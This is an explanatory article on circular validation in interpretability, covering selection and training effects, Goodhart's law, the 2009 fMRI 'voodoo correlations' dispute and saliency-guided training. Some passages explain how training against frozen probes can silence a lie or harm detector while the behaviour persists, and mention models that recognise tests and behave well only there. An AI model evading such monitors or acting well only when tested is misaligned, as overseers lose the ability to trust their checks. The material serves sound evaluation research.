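# Circular validation when interpretability methods both shape and grade a model

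## What circular validation is and how it inflates a score

Circular validation means grading a model with evidence that is not independent of the method used to select its features or train it. It arises in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what neural networks have learned and why they behave as they do. Training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside a network, and nobody can tell what the network is doing by looking at those numbers. Researchers therefore build explanation methods, which turn the numbers into something a person can inspect.

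Researchers first applied interpretability methods mainly to finished models, but developers now also use them to build models. If developers later grade a model with the same method that shaped it, or a closely related one, the score can rise without any change in the property it is meant to measure. For example, if a developer trains a network until a lie detector stops firing, a report that the detector no longer fires is true but provides very little evidence about whether the network still lies.

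### Explanation methods and the three ways they shape a model

A saliency map scores each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, by how much it influenced the model's output. The simplest method uses the size of the gradient, |∂f/∂xᵢ|, which is how fast the output f would change if pixel xᵢ changed slightly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that such a map shows which pixels mattered but not how the network used them, and that different saliency methods can give substantially different maps for the same prediction.

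A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a network's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output. Researchers often use plain logistic regression and train it on examples where they already know the answer, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a statement is false. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction one of its principles for the field.

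A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features drawn from a large set. Researchers try to name each feature from the inputs that activate it. A circuit is a set of components inside the model that together produce some behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, researchers disable it and measure how much of the behaviour disappears, or disable everything else and measure how much remains.

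All of these methods can produce explanations that look right but are wrong. Researchers want faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) uses a thought experiment to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. If the explanation stays the same but the system behind it is replaced with one that reaches its decisions differently, the explanation will be just as convincing to a reader but no longer faithful.

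A shaping method is an explanation method that a developer uses to choose features, set a training loss or reward, or design the network. The grading method is the explanation method or metric used to score the model afterwards.

Choosing features is the most direct kind of shaping. PISCES, a technique described in a survey by Barez and colleagues, deletes a concept from a language model by selecting the SAE features whose correlation with the concept exceeds a threshold and editing the weights that carry them. According to the survey, the edited model's accuracy on the unwanted concept falls to near chance. The grade would have been circular if it had measured whether the same SAE features still activated, but accuracy measures the model's behaviour, independently of the autoencoder. Other methods select among the inputs, and *Have We Learned to Explain* (2021) deals with the danger that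 the selection comes to encode the prediction.

A developer can also put an explanation into the training signal, for instance by penalising the model when a probe detects an unwanted property or rewarding it when the probe doesn't. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) credits Papadatos and Freedman with early evidence that this works. In 2024, they reduced sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with its user, by penalising a probe's predictions during training.

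Interpretability can also be built into a model's architecture. A concept bottleneck model forces its computation through a layer of concepts that people have named in advance, while other designs limit how many connections or features can be active. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues for this approach on the grounds that the features an SAE finds in a finished model have no structural tie to the pathway that produces the predictions.

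Other researchers want to use these same methods for grading. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability could detect faulty mechanisms that benchmark scores miss, provided that its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. One reason for wanting this, given by Barez and colleagues, is that a model can learn to recognise a test and behave well only there, so its outputs may not reveal the problem. Using the methods for training competes with using them for grading. The 2026 post *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* defends research on training with internal signals as a normal part of safety work that could plausibly be very helpful. A commenter on that post objected to selling the technique to frontier AI companies, because interpretability tools have to serve as "our held-out test set for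 alignment".

### What shaping and grading can share

The statistical precursor of circular validation is double dipping, which means using the same data to select what to analyse and to analyse it. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) criticises the practice in brain research. Selecting first and measuring afterwards is sound if the measurement would be independent of the selection if there were no real effect. Otherwise, the two are called non-independent, and the selection biases the measurement. Reusing data is the best-known source of non-independence, but trained models have at least three others.

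Validation is circular when the developer chooses features by their scores on a set of inputs and then reports their scores on the same inputs. Quirks of that sample helped the chosen features score well during selection, and they also inflate the reported scores.

Validation can be circular even when the inputs are new, if the explanation method is the same. If a saliency method overrates sharp edges in photographs, it will do so in new photographs too, and a network that the method helped to shape will again score higher than it should.

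Validation can also be circular when training and evaluation use different explanation methods but share a metric. A developer might train a model with a penalty on saliency that falls outside the main object in a picture, then use another saliency method to report the share of saliency inside the object. If saliency inside the object is a poor proxy for sound reasoning, the score from the second method has the same flaw. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, described a similar problem in 2023. He complained that researchers sometimes evaluate an interpretability tool by the same loss function they optimised to make it, which goes wrong unless that loss is exactly what they care about. He included some of his own earlier work among the studies that had relied on proxy measures alone. His complaint was about tools, but it applies equally to models that people build with them.

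Language models now write descriptions of SAE features and rate explanations. If the same language model helps a developer decide which features to keep and later rates how understandable the result is, its biases affect both steps. For example, a model biased towards short, tidy descriptions will rate them highly both times, regardless of what the network computes.

Any of the four can occur alone, so a developer who has removed one may wrongly believe the grade is now independent. Neuroscientists have had the same problem. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* distinguishes circular analyses of noise from circular analyses of knowledge, which can be just as hard to notice.

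Barez and colleagues describe a test that shares little with the usual shaping methods. People predict what a model will do on held-out inputs, some with the explanation and some without, and the grade is the difference in accuracy between the two groups. Such studies are slow and expensive, which is partly why reusing an existing score is attractive.

### The selection effect

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate features, all equally good, each with a true quality of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. An explanation method scores them with errors that average zero, follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.05, and are independent from one feature to the next. The developer keeps the top scorer. The expected maximum of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24, so the winner's score will be about

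0.70 + 3.24 × 0.05 = 0.86.

The winning feature's score is 0.16 too high, even though the method is unbiased on any single feature. The excess comes entirely from picking the largest of many noisy scores, and it grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 0.08 for ten to 0.13 for a hundred and 0.19 for ten thousand.

A second method then grades the winner. Its errors have the same standard deviation as the first method's and correlate with them with coefficient ρ. If the first method's error on a feature was e, the second method's expected error is ρe. With ρ = 0.8, the second score includes on average 0.8 × 0.16, or about 0.13, of the excess. A feature worth 0.70 therefore scores 0.83 on average, which the developer may take for confirmation. If ρ were 0, the average score would be 0.70.

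Such a correlation arises when each error is the sum of two parts with equal variances. One part is sampling noise, which depends on the inputs in the data set. The other is fixed method error, which the method makes about this feature on any data. Because their variances are equal, each part accounts on average for half of the winner's 0.16. Fresh data replaces the sampling noise with a new draw but leaves the method error unchanged.

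| How the developer grades the winner | Correlation with the first error | Excess that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, same method | 1 | 0.16 |
| Fresh data, same method | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Same data, unrelated method | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Fresh data, unrelated method | 0 | 0 |

(The third row assumes that sampling noise affects both methods alike.)

The example assumes that sampling noise and method error contribute equally to the winner's excess. That probably overstates how much fresh data helps in machine learning, where inputs are often plentiful. If the developer had a hundred times as many inputs, the standard deviation of the sampling noise would fall to a tenth, while the method error would stay the same. The winner's excess would drop from 0.16 to about 0.12, nearly all of it method error. Checking the winner on new inputs would lower its score by only about 0.001, so the two scores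 would be almost identical and both would still be about 0.12 too high.

Fixed method error occurs in practice. Hu and colleagues collect cases in which the result depends on the measurement method. One is activation patching, which tests components by swapping activations between runs. Its results can change with how researchers corrupt the input and which metric they choose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly distinguishes estimation error, which standard statistics can handle, from measuring a quantity other than the one the claim is about. More data reduces estimation error but does not correct for measuring the wrong quantity.

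Real candidates also differ in quality, so suppose their true qualities have a standard deviation of 0.05 around a mean of 0.70. The top candidate now scores about 0.23 above the average, and half of that gap is error while the rest is a real difference in quality. The developer has found a better feature but overstated its quality by about 0.11. Selecting by an explanation method can therefore be worthwhile even when the winning score is useless as a grade.

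### The training effect

Unlike selection, which leaves the candidates unchanged, training changes the model. It can therefore produce a false score in a second way, even without noise.

Suppose a concept c equals +1 when the network is about to give a false answer and −1 otherwise, each half the time. The network stores the concept in two coordinates of its activations, so h₁ = c and h₂ = c. A developer fits a probe that happens to read only the first coordinate, and the probe is right every time. The developer then freezes the probe while the model trains and adds a penalty λh₁² to the training loss, hoping to remove the concept.

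The gradient of that penalty is 2λh₁ along the first coordinate and zero along the second, so the penalty shrinks h₁ towards zero and does not act on h₂. Once h₁ is zero for every input, the frozen probe always gives the same answer and is right half the time, which is chance. It also scores at chance on fresh data, because h₁ is zero there too. A probe refitted to the changed model puts its weight on h₂ and reads the concept perfectly. Any later part of the network that relies on h₂ works as before and still produces the same false answers.

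Elazar and Goldberg (2018) found a similar effect in text classifiers. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, they trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets and an opposing classifier to predict the author's race, as inferred from dialect, from the network's activations. They also trained the network to make that classifier fail. After 50 passes through the data, the opposing classifier's accuracy was 49.0%, where guessing gives 50%. They then trained a new classifier on the finished network, with the same architecture and data, and its accuracy was 56.0%. On tweets not used in the training, it was 59.7%. The figure had been 64.5% without adversarial training, so adversarial training had removed some of the information about race, but much less than one would infer from the 49.0%.

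This was a harder test than the toy case because the opposing classifier kept learning throughout, yet it still gave too favourable a reading. Elazar and Goldberg exposed the discrepancy by changing the classifier while using the same data. In language models, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that training against frozen probes can bring the loss to zero while harmful compliance persists.

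A refitted probe can find a concept that has moved but is still readable by this type of probe, though it can miss one that has changed into a form the probe cannot read. Suppose the network stores a random sign r in the first coordinate and the product rc in the second. Multiplying the two recovers c exactly, but neither coordinate alone carries any information about c, and a logistic regression on the pair learns weights of zero and does no better than guessing.

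Splitting the data removes the selection effect to the extent that sampling noise caused it, because the error is in a measurement and a new sample gives a new measurement. Splitting does not remove the training effect. The frozen probe still measures the first coordinate correctly, but training has broken the connection between that coordinate and the concept for all data, including the held-out split.

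### Overfitting and Goodhart's law

Ordinary overfitting happens when a model fits chance patterns in its training sample. In an extreme example from Kriegeskorte and colleagues, a flat boundary in a space of 100 dimensions can always separate 100 data points into their two classes, even if both classes come from the same distribution. Perfect accuracy on those points is therefore no evidence that the classes differ. Testing on new points reveals the error. The part of the selection effect that comes from sampling noise is overfitting of this kind. Kriegeskorte and colleagues treat selection as weighting with every weight either zero or one, and picking the best of 1,000 features fits noise just as tuning 1,000 weights does.

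The standard check for overfitting does not detect the training effect. It compares scores on training data with scores on fresh data, and in the toy case both are 50%. A developer who knows only this check would conclude that the concept was gone and that the result generalises.

Goodhart's law describes more of the problem. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The usual modern wording is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind the law, following Manheim and Garrabrant. The regressional kind, which includes the selection effect, arises whenever a measure tracks the goal imperfectly, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. In the extremal kind, optimisation pushes the measure into a range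 where its old correlation with the goal no longer holds.

The training effect fits best under the causal kind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this kind with answer length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be both long and good, even though making an answer longer doesn't improve it. In the toy network, the first coordinate correlated with false answers because both depended on c, so emptying it did not fix the answers. The fourth kind, the adversarial, requires a system that actively manipulates the measure, and the 2022 paper judged the models in its experiments too weak for that. In the toy network, following the gradient produces the effect without any such manipulation.

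El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the harm this pressure does depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, that is, on how common very large discrepancies are. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it does damage. The worked example used normal errors, which have thin tails, and its top-scoring feature was still better than average. Long tails make useless or damaging outcomes more likely, and a developer usually does not know how long the tail of an explanation method's errors is.

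The law also applies when nobody trains on the measure directly. Schuff and colleagues studied ten systems from the public leaderboard of HotpotQA, a test in which a system answers a question and marks the sentences that support its answer. The leaderboard scores those sentences by their overlap with sentences that human annotators chose. These scores correlated poorly with the ratings people gave the systems in the study. The scores also became less informative the more often they were used.

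Goodhart's law and circular validation can each occur without the other. A developer may optimise a probe's score until it means nothing, then grade the model with an independent test. This is Goodhart's law without circular validation, and the test will reveal the problem. Circular validation occurs alone when a developer picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good features and publishes that score. The published grade is 0.16 too high, though the choice has not made the model worse.

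## The brain-imaging dispute over non-independent analysis

In 2009 a dispute over functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) made double dipping widely known in brain research. An fMRI scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby neurons. It divides the brain into small boxes called voxels, each 1 to 125 cubic millimetres in volume, and measures all of them every two or three seconds. A full scan has 40,000 to 500,000 voxels. Almost any task engages most of the brain, so researchers usually analyse a contrast, the difference in a voxel's activity between two tasks.

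To summarise so many numbers, researchers choose a group of voxels, called a region of interest, and average over it. They can choose voxels by anatomy, such as every voxel in the amygdala, or by function, such as every voxel that responds more to words than to meaningless patterns. The dispute concerned functional selection in studies where researchers picked voxels because they showed an effect and then reported the size of that same effect.

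### Correlations above the expected ceiling

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, began with correlations that seemed too high. In one study, 13 people experienced rejection in a game, and their reported distress correlated at 0.88 with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region deep in the front of the brain. In another, proneness to anxiety correlated at 0.96 with a brain response to angry speech. An earlier version had circulated online as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience", a title the paper's critics resented.

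Their suspicion rested on an old result about measurement. The reliability of a measure is how well it correlates with itself when researchers repeat it on the same people. Noise in either of two measures weakens the correlation between them, so that on average

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

Vul and colleagues judged from earlier studies that personality and emotion questionnaires rarely have a reliability above 0.8, and that fMRI measures of single voxels rarely exceed 0.7. With those reliabilities, the expected observed correlation would be √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75 (they gave 0.74), even if a trait and a brain region were perfectly correlated. A perfect correlation is itself far-fetched, since one region, in one task, would have to account for all the differences between people on the trait.

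They searched the literature and found 55 articles with 274 significant correlations between brain activity and a trait. Many were above 0.74. The methods sections were too brief to explain how the correlations were computed, so they emailed the authors questions and got details on 53 of the articles. In 28 of these, the researchers had selected voxels because their activity correlated with the trait, then used the same data to compute the correlation they reported.

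### How the selected voxels produce the number

The procedure in those 28 articles had four steps:

1. The researchers record a behavioural score for each person, such as a questionnaire result, and an activity value for each of the person's voxels.
2. For every voxel separately, they correlate activity with the behavioural score across people. This can give thousands of correlations.
3. They keep the voxels whose correlation passes a statistical threshold.
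4. They average the activity of those voxels, or take the single best one, and report how strongly it correlates with the same behavioural scores.

The third step guarantees a high number in the fourth. Vul and colleagues demonstrated this by simulating 1,000 experiments, each with 10 subjects, 10,000 voxels and one behavioural measure. Every value was random, so the true correlation was zero everywhere. They kept voxels with a positive correlation at p < 0.01, meaning chance alone would produce a correlation that strong less than once in a hundred tries. With 10,000 voxels, about 100 still pass a one-sided test at that level.

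With only 10 subjects, a voxel needs a correlation above 0.7 to pass the threshold, and the correlations of the voxels that pass average about 0.8. Averaging the voxels' activity before correlating it with the behavioural scores gives an even higher figure. The chosen voxels all resemble the scores by chance, and averaging preserves this shared resemblance while partly cancelling the rest of their noise. When the result is plotted, the points lie close to a line with no outliers, even though the activity and the scores are unrelated.

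Vul and colleagues also tried the procedure outside neuroscience. They correlated the temperature at a weather station on Adak Island, Alaska, with the prices of 3,315 financial instruments on the New York Stock Exchange over 10 trading days. The instruments that passed a high threshold had an average correlation of −0.87 with the temperature. This correlation is no basis for investing, because those instruments have no reason to follow the Alaskan weather the next week.

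Non-independent selection can also make two groups appear to differ. A 2006 study by Takahashi and colleagues reported that activity in the insula correlated with jealousy about emotional infidelity at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. In the posterior superior temporal sulcus, the correlation was 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. But the researchers had picked the first location for its correlation in men and the second for its correlation in women. The other sex was not a proper control group in either case, because its correlation had not gone through the same selection. Each region therefore had one inflated correlation and one unbiased one, and random data could have produced the same pattern.

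The error is much older than brain scanning. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"*, traced it to a 1950 paper by Edward Cureton on psychological tests. Cureton chose test items for their ability to predict random outcomes, then assessed the test on the same data. The test appeared highly valid, but Cureton's interpretation of all validity figures computed this way was "Baloney!"

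### How common the error was

Vul and colleagues had looked at one kind of study in a few areas of psychology. Kriegeskorte and colleagues surveyed fMRI research as a whole, reading every fMRI paper published in 2008 in five leading journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. Of the 134 papers, 57 (42%) contained at least one non-independent analysis, and another 14% described their methods too sparsely to tell. The survey did not measure how much these analyses distorted the results. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not think that all 57 papers were wrong in their main claims, since the distortion may be small and a paper's conclusion may not depend on the distorted result.

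They did show that it can be very large. In their first example, people in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers wanted to know whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, revealed the object's category and which judgement the person was making. They selected every voxel in the region whose activity differed significantly between any two conditions. Then they divided the data, training a classifier on the odd-numbered scanner runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones.

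The classifier identified both the category and the task with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Kriegeskorte and colleagues got equivalent results when they replaced the brain data with random numbers. They had used all the runs to select the voxels before dividing the runs into training and test sets. This selection favoured voxels that happened to behave alike in the odd and even runs, so the test runs were not independent of the training runs.

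After they corrected the selection, accuracy on the random data fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the category fell to about 75% but remained significant. Before the correction, the real effect and the spurious one had looked equally convincing.

Their second example was milder but in some ways more troubling, because they selected the voxels well. They simulated a brain with a single active region of 100 voxels that responded equally to conditions A and B and did not respond to C or D. They searched for voxels more active in A than in D, using a strict threshold and correcting for the number of tests, and found the right region. They then used the same data to test whether the region responded more to A than to B, although the true difference was zero.

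A correct test at the 0.05 level would produce about 5 false positives in 100 runs. This one produced 20, and 9 at the 0.01 level. The bias came from the edge of the region, where noise determined which voxels were included. A voxel was more likely to be included if noise raised its response to A, and that same noise then affected the comparison with B. The selection criterion differed from the final comparison, but both involved condition A. Choosing the region using separate data removed the bias.

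### The defence of whole-brain regression

Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, replied that Vul and colleagues had criticized a two-step inference that the researchers had not made. A whole-brain regression tests every voxel once and reports those that pass. On this account, that single step is valid, and the claim that a correlation exists at a certain place depends only on it. Researchers then report the correlation to describe the voxels they have found, and plot the data to show that a few outliers did not produce the result, so there is no second test for the selection to bias. Lieberman and colleagues added that the emailed survey questions covered only how people plotted their data, so the answers could not show how they had reached their conclusions.

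Matthew Lieberman explained the distinction with college grades in an interview with the science writer Jonah Lehrer, *In Defense of the Value of Social Neuroscience*. It would be circular to pick out the students who did better in psychology than in sociology, compare their grades, and conclude that psychology is the easier course. But a researcher could instead test each college in the country to find which ones give higher grades in psychology, then describe the grades at the colleges where the difference is significant. Lieberman said neuroscientists were doing the second thing, with places in the brain instead of colleges.

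For this defence to work, the threshold has to allow for the number of tests. If a researcher tests 100,000 voxels at the 0.05 level, about 5,000 will pass by chance. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, pointed out that brain imaging had standard methods for this. One method sets the threshold high enough that the chance of even one false positive anywhere in the brain is at most 5%. They argued that the voxels that pass such a threshold are mostly or entirely true positives, and that a simulation of pure noise is therefore irrelevant.

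The critics also disputed the ceiling. Lieberman objected that an average ceiling does not apply to a study whose measures are more reliable than average. He said the questionnaire was more reliable than average in a study he had co-written, which was a main target of the criticism. Nichols and Poline objected that the formula concerns the correlation in the population, while the correlation in a sample varies around it. They calculated that with 25 subjects, a sample correlation of 0.9 would be consistent with a population correlation of 0.7.

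Their calculation used an approximation that fails for strong correlations. Their footnote mentions a more accurate method, Fisher's transformation, which gives a 95% range of about 0.42 to 0.86 for samples of 25 when the true correlation is 0.7. A correlation of 0.9 falls outside that range, but with 12 subjects the range extends to 0.91. The objection is therefore sound for the smallest studies, where almost any correlation can turn up.

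Lieberman and colleagues had two more arguments that the results were not noise. In their simulations, samples of 18 subjects, the average in the surveyed studies, rarely produced a correlation of 0.8 when the true correlation was zero. Lieberman also told Lehrer that spurious correlations should appear at random places in the brain. Yet studies of empathy for pain, fear of pain and social rejection had all found correlations in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which surgeons sometimes lesion to treat chronic pain.

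Critics of Vul and colleagues accepted that the reported correlations were too high, but thought the excess was modest. In the data Vul and colleagues had collected, the average non-independent correlation was only about 0.12 higher than the average independent one.

### Whether an effect exists and how large it is

The defenders were largely asking whether a correlation exists at some place in the brain, while Vul and colleagues were mainly asking how strong it is. Researchers can answer the first question with a properly corrected threshold, but a stricter threshold makes the second harder to answer because it selects voxels whose noise inflates the measured correlation more.

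In their reply, Vul and colleagues agreed that a properly corrected whole-brain analysis is a valid way to find correlations that differ from zero. They also withdrew the suggestion that correlations above 0.74 were impossible, since the only absolute limit on a sample correlation is 1. The 0.74 figure was an expected value under a generous assumption, and the many higher values in the literature still needed explaining. Of the 78 correlations above 0.74, 66 came from non-independent analyses.

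They did not accept that researchers had treated the correlations only as descriptions. In a 2005 paper, Eisenberger, Lieberman and Satpute reported that brain activity explained 74% of the variance in how accurately people sense their own bodies, while a questionnaire explained 16%. They suggested that brain measures might let personality research explain much more than questionnaires could. This comparison makes sense only if both percentages estimate the strength of a relationship, but selection had inflated the figure for brain activity and not the one for the questionnaire. Lieberman had therefore used such a number as an estimate in his own work, even if his defence is right about how the field should read them.

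The figure of 0.12 is also weak. It comes from comparing two different groups of studies, and the independent correlations were probably too high themselves, since most were published because they were significant. Lieberman and colleagues argued that these correlations could instead be too low, because researchers who choose voxels that respond consistently in everyone are choosing voxels on which people differ little, and a narrow spread lowers a correlation. Vul and colleagues checked this by comparing regions chosen by such a response with regions chosen by anatomy alone, and found no significant difference in the correlations.

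The best evidence on the size of the inflation would be a reanalysis of each study with independent data. Vul and colleagues knew of only one such reanalysis, by Poldrack and Mumford, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56, reducing the variance explained from 66% to 31%. A single case cannot give a typical figure, but it shows that the inflation can be far more than 0.12 and that a substantial correlation can remain.

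Vul and colleagues kept one serious objection about whether the effects existed, which was that some researchers had applied the corrections wrongly. The 2003 study of social rejection had counted a result as significant when at least 10 neighbouring voxels each passed p < 0.005, and had put the chance of a false positive at less than one in a million per voxel. When Vul and colleagues simulated noise with the same settings, a cluster of that size appeared in nearly every run. They thought the researchers had taken the figure from a table that applied to a single flat slice, not a whole volume. A valid threshold would have required 41 neighbouring voxels. Vul and colleagues found the same mistake in other papers but said that most of the literature was free of it.

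Vul and colleagues also answered the argument from sample size. The studies in the survey averaged 18 subjects, but those that reported correlations of 0.8 or more averaged 12 and never had more than 16. They also asked how close two clusters had to be, in brains that differ in shape, to count as a replication of the same location. Even if a location recurs, that is evidence only that a correlation exists. Confirming its size would require measuring it in new people, in a region chosen independently, and they knew of no case where anyone had done this for the correlations they criticised.

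The two sides also disagreed about whether the size of a correlation matters. Vul and colleagues argued that a weak correlation can arise in many uninteresting ways. For instance, anxious people may drink more coffee or breathe faster, and both affect the fMRI signal. Lieberman replied that aspirin's effect on heart attacks accounted for less than 1% of the variance in a large trial, yet it saved lives. The comparison doesn't quite hold, because the trial gave some people aspirin and others a placebo, so even a small difference pointed to the drug. Researchers can't assign personality traits in this way, so a small correlation between a trait and activity in a brain region could more easily have some other cause.

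In *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging*, the statisticians Lindquist and Gelman found merit on both sides. They thought it was unclear how often researchers had made a two-step inference, and that Lieberman and colleagues had a compelling case that it was uncommon. If researchers correct properly, they can conclude that certain voxels have a nonzero correlation, but the correlation they report "will be radically inflated". Lindquist and Gelman also doubted that researchers should be asking whether a correlation exists, because so many things affect blood flow in the brain that a large enough study would find nonzero correlations almost everywhere.

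Lindquist and Gelman proposed estimating all the voxels together in a multilevel model. The model pulls each voxel's estimate towards the overall average, with a stronger pull on noisier estimates. In the earlier example, 1,000 features varied in quality as much as their scores varied in error, so the right correction would remove half of the winner's lead over the average. But the model can correct only for noise that it includes, so it would treat fixed method error as part of a feature's quality.

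The distinction between whether an effect exists and how large it is also applies to trained models. A corrected test can show that the best of 1,000 features tracks deception to some degree, but a developer who wants to rely on that feature as a lie detector needs to know how well it tracks deception.

### Small samples and large correlations

Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed with Vul and colleagues that the correlations were inflated, probably by even more than they had suggested, but blamed small samples. Suppose researchers choose 10 brain regions in advance by anatomy, scan 20 people, and use a significance threshold of 0.005 to allow for the 10 tests. If the true correlation in each region is 0.4, a sample correlation must reach 0.6 to be significant, which happens 13% of the time. The significant correlations average 0.69, so a paper that emphasises them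 exaggerates the effect even though the researchers chose every region independently.

With the stricter threshold of 0.001 that is common in whole-brain studies, a true correlation of 0.3 is estimated at 0.73 on average when it reaches significance in a sample of 20. Yarkoni also described two studies of the same effect. The first scanned 14 people and found correlations between −0.63 and −0.84, while the second scanned 53 and found a correlation of −0.28.

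Small samples can mislead researchers about where an effect is, as well as how large it is. If a trait correlates at 0.3 with activity in half the brain, a study of 20 people will detect the correlation in only a few spots and overstate its strength there. The researchers may then report a strong, highly localised link when the real one is weak and widespread.

Yarkoni argued that the inflated correlations came mainly from low statistical power (a low probability of detecting an effect that exists) and less from non-independence. Vul and colleagues replied that the two causes work together, and the arithmetic supports this. As with the 1,000 equally good features, the excess grows with the number of candidates, here voxels, and with the noise in each score, which is greater when researchers scan fewer people. When the true correlation is near zero, the standard deviation of a sample correlation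 is about 0.23 with 20 people and 0.02 with 2,000, so selection can add little to the correlation when the sample is very large.

Later work has confirmed how much sample size matters. WashU Medicine reports that Scott Marek and colleagues found that correlations between brain and behaviour in samples of 25 people, the median in published work, usually failed to replicate in a separate sample. As samples grew into the thousands, the correlations became more reproducible but smaller. The median reproducible correlation was 0.01, while published papers routinely reported 0.2 or more. Studies of the average response to a task need fewer subjects than studies of differences between people, but small samples make their results less replicable too. *Small sample sizes reduce the replicability of task-based fMRI studies* (2018) tested eleven tasks and found that even samples of 100 gave results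 well short of perfectly replicable.

Researchers were slow to act on this. In *Double dipping revisited*, Button (2019) looked back on the ten years since 2009 and answered, optimistically, that double dipping was "not yet" a thing of the past. The average fMRI study in 2015 still had only 19 participants. Splitting such a small sample into one half for selection and another for measurement greatly reduces statistical power, so researchers had tended to keep the sample whole and look for selection criteria that did not depend on the result. Few researchers publicly registered their study plans, either. On one widely used registry, Button found 102 registrations related to fMRI since 2013, compared with about 26,000 fMRI articles published in the same period.

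Button reported no new count of circular analyses, so the 42% figure is for 2008 and can't be taken as the current rate.

Selection can also affect which results get published. Researchers can seldom measure this because they cannot see other people's unpublished results, but a group at the University of Liverpool could examine its own. In *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, Makin, Tyson-Carr and colleagues (2022) released ten years of data on an electrical brain response to seeing symmetrical patterns. The catalogue covers 2,215 participants in 40 projects, 23 of which were unpublished or still under review.

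The response averaged −1.14 microvolts in published work and −0.80 in unpublished work, with a more negative value meaning a stronger response. Relying on the published results alone would overestimate the strength of the overall average, −0.95, by about a fifth. Makin and colleagues doubted that publication bias explained the gap, because the experiments used different patterns and tasks. Both sets of results clearly show a real response.

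Even this group had been running studies that were too small for some of its questions. An experiment would need 38 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a response of half a microvolt. The median experiment had 24, which gives a 60% chance, so an exact repeat of an experiment that found such a response would miss it four times in ten.

### Circular analysis of knowledge

Larger samples and separate data for selection protect against noise, but neither removes a wider kind of circularity that Mikail Rubinov describes in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*. In a circular analysis of knowledge, researchers test a new model of the brain in a way that almost always leads them to accept it, because the evidence for it follows from facts already known.

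Anatomists have long known that neighbouring brain regions are more likely to be connected than distant ones. That fact alone makes a brain look very different from a network with the same number of connections placed at random. Suppose a researcher claims that evolution arranged the brain's wiring to carry messages quickly, and counts it as support that a map of real connections is far more orderly than such random networks. A rival claim that evolution arranged the wiring to save energy, or to survive injury, could pass the same test.

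The result in this example does not depend on chance. Scanning a thousand more people and choosing every measure in advance would not change it, because neighbouring regions are connected in their brains too. The claim is properly tested only when the artificial networks also favour short connections, since the comparison then shows whether the brain has any order beyond what the links between neighbouring regions already explain.

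## Models trained on saliency maps and scored with saliency maps

Several groups have trained neural networks to give cleaner or higher-scoring saliency maps, then used saliency maps to show that the networks had become more interpretable. Brain researchers can choose which voxels to report, but they can't change a brain in this way to make its voxels score better.

In 1992, Drucker and LeCun penalised large input gradients to help networks generalise. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, describes a more targeted penalty. A person marks the inputs that should not matter for a given example, and the training loss includes the squared gradients at those inputs. Ross then graded the networks on accuracy, using test data in which a misleading pattern from the training data no longer held. This grade is independent of the gradients, because a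 network that still relied on the pattern would have made mistakes on the test data even if its gradients at the marked inputs were small.

### Saliency-guided training

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, proposed a method that needs no human marks. They reasoned that if gradients describe a network faithfully, irrelevant features should have gradients near zero. For each batch of training examples, the method works as follows:

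1. Compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to every input feature.
2. Rank the features by gradient and select the lowest k.
3. Mask the selected features. In images and time series, random values from the feature's normal range replace them. In text, the previous high-ranked word replaces each low-ranked word.
4. Run the network on both the original input X and the masked input X̃, and compute the loss.
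5. Update the network's weights to reduce the loss.

The loss is

cross-entropy(f(X), y) + λ · KL(f(X) ‖ f(X̃)).

The cross-entropy is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. The KL divergence is zero when the two outputs are identical and grows as they become more different, so any reliance on low-gradient features raises the loss. Ismail and colleagues always set λ to 1. They masked half the pixels in images and 60% to 80% of the words in text.

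Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 99.4% to 99.3% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 92.0% to 91.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

### The evidence for better explanations

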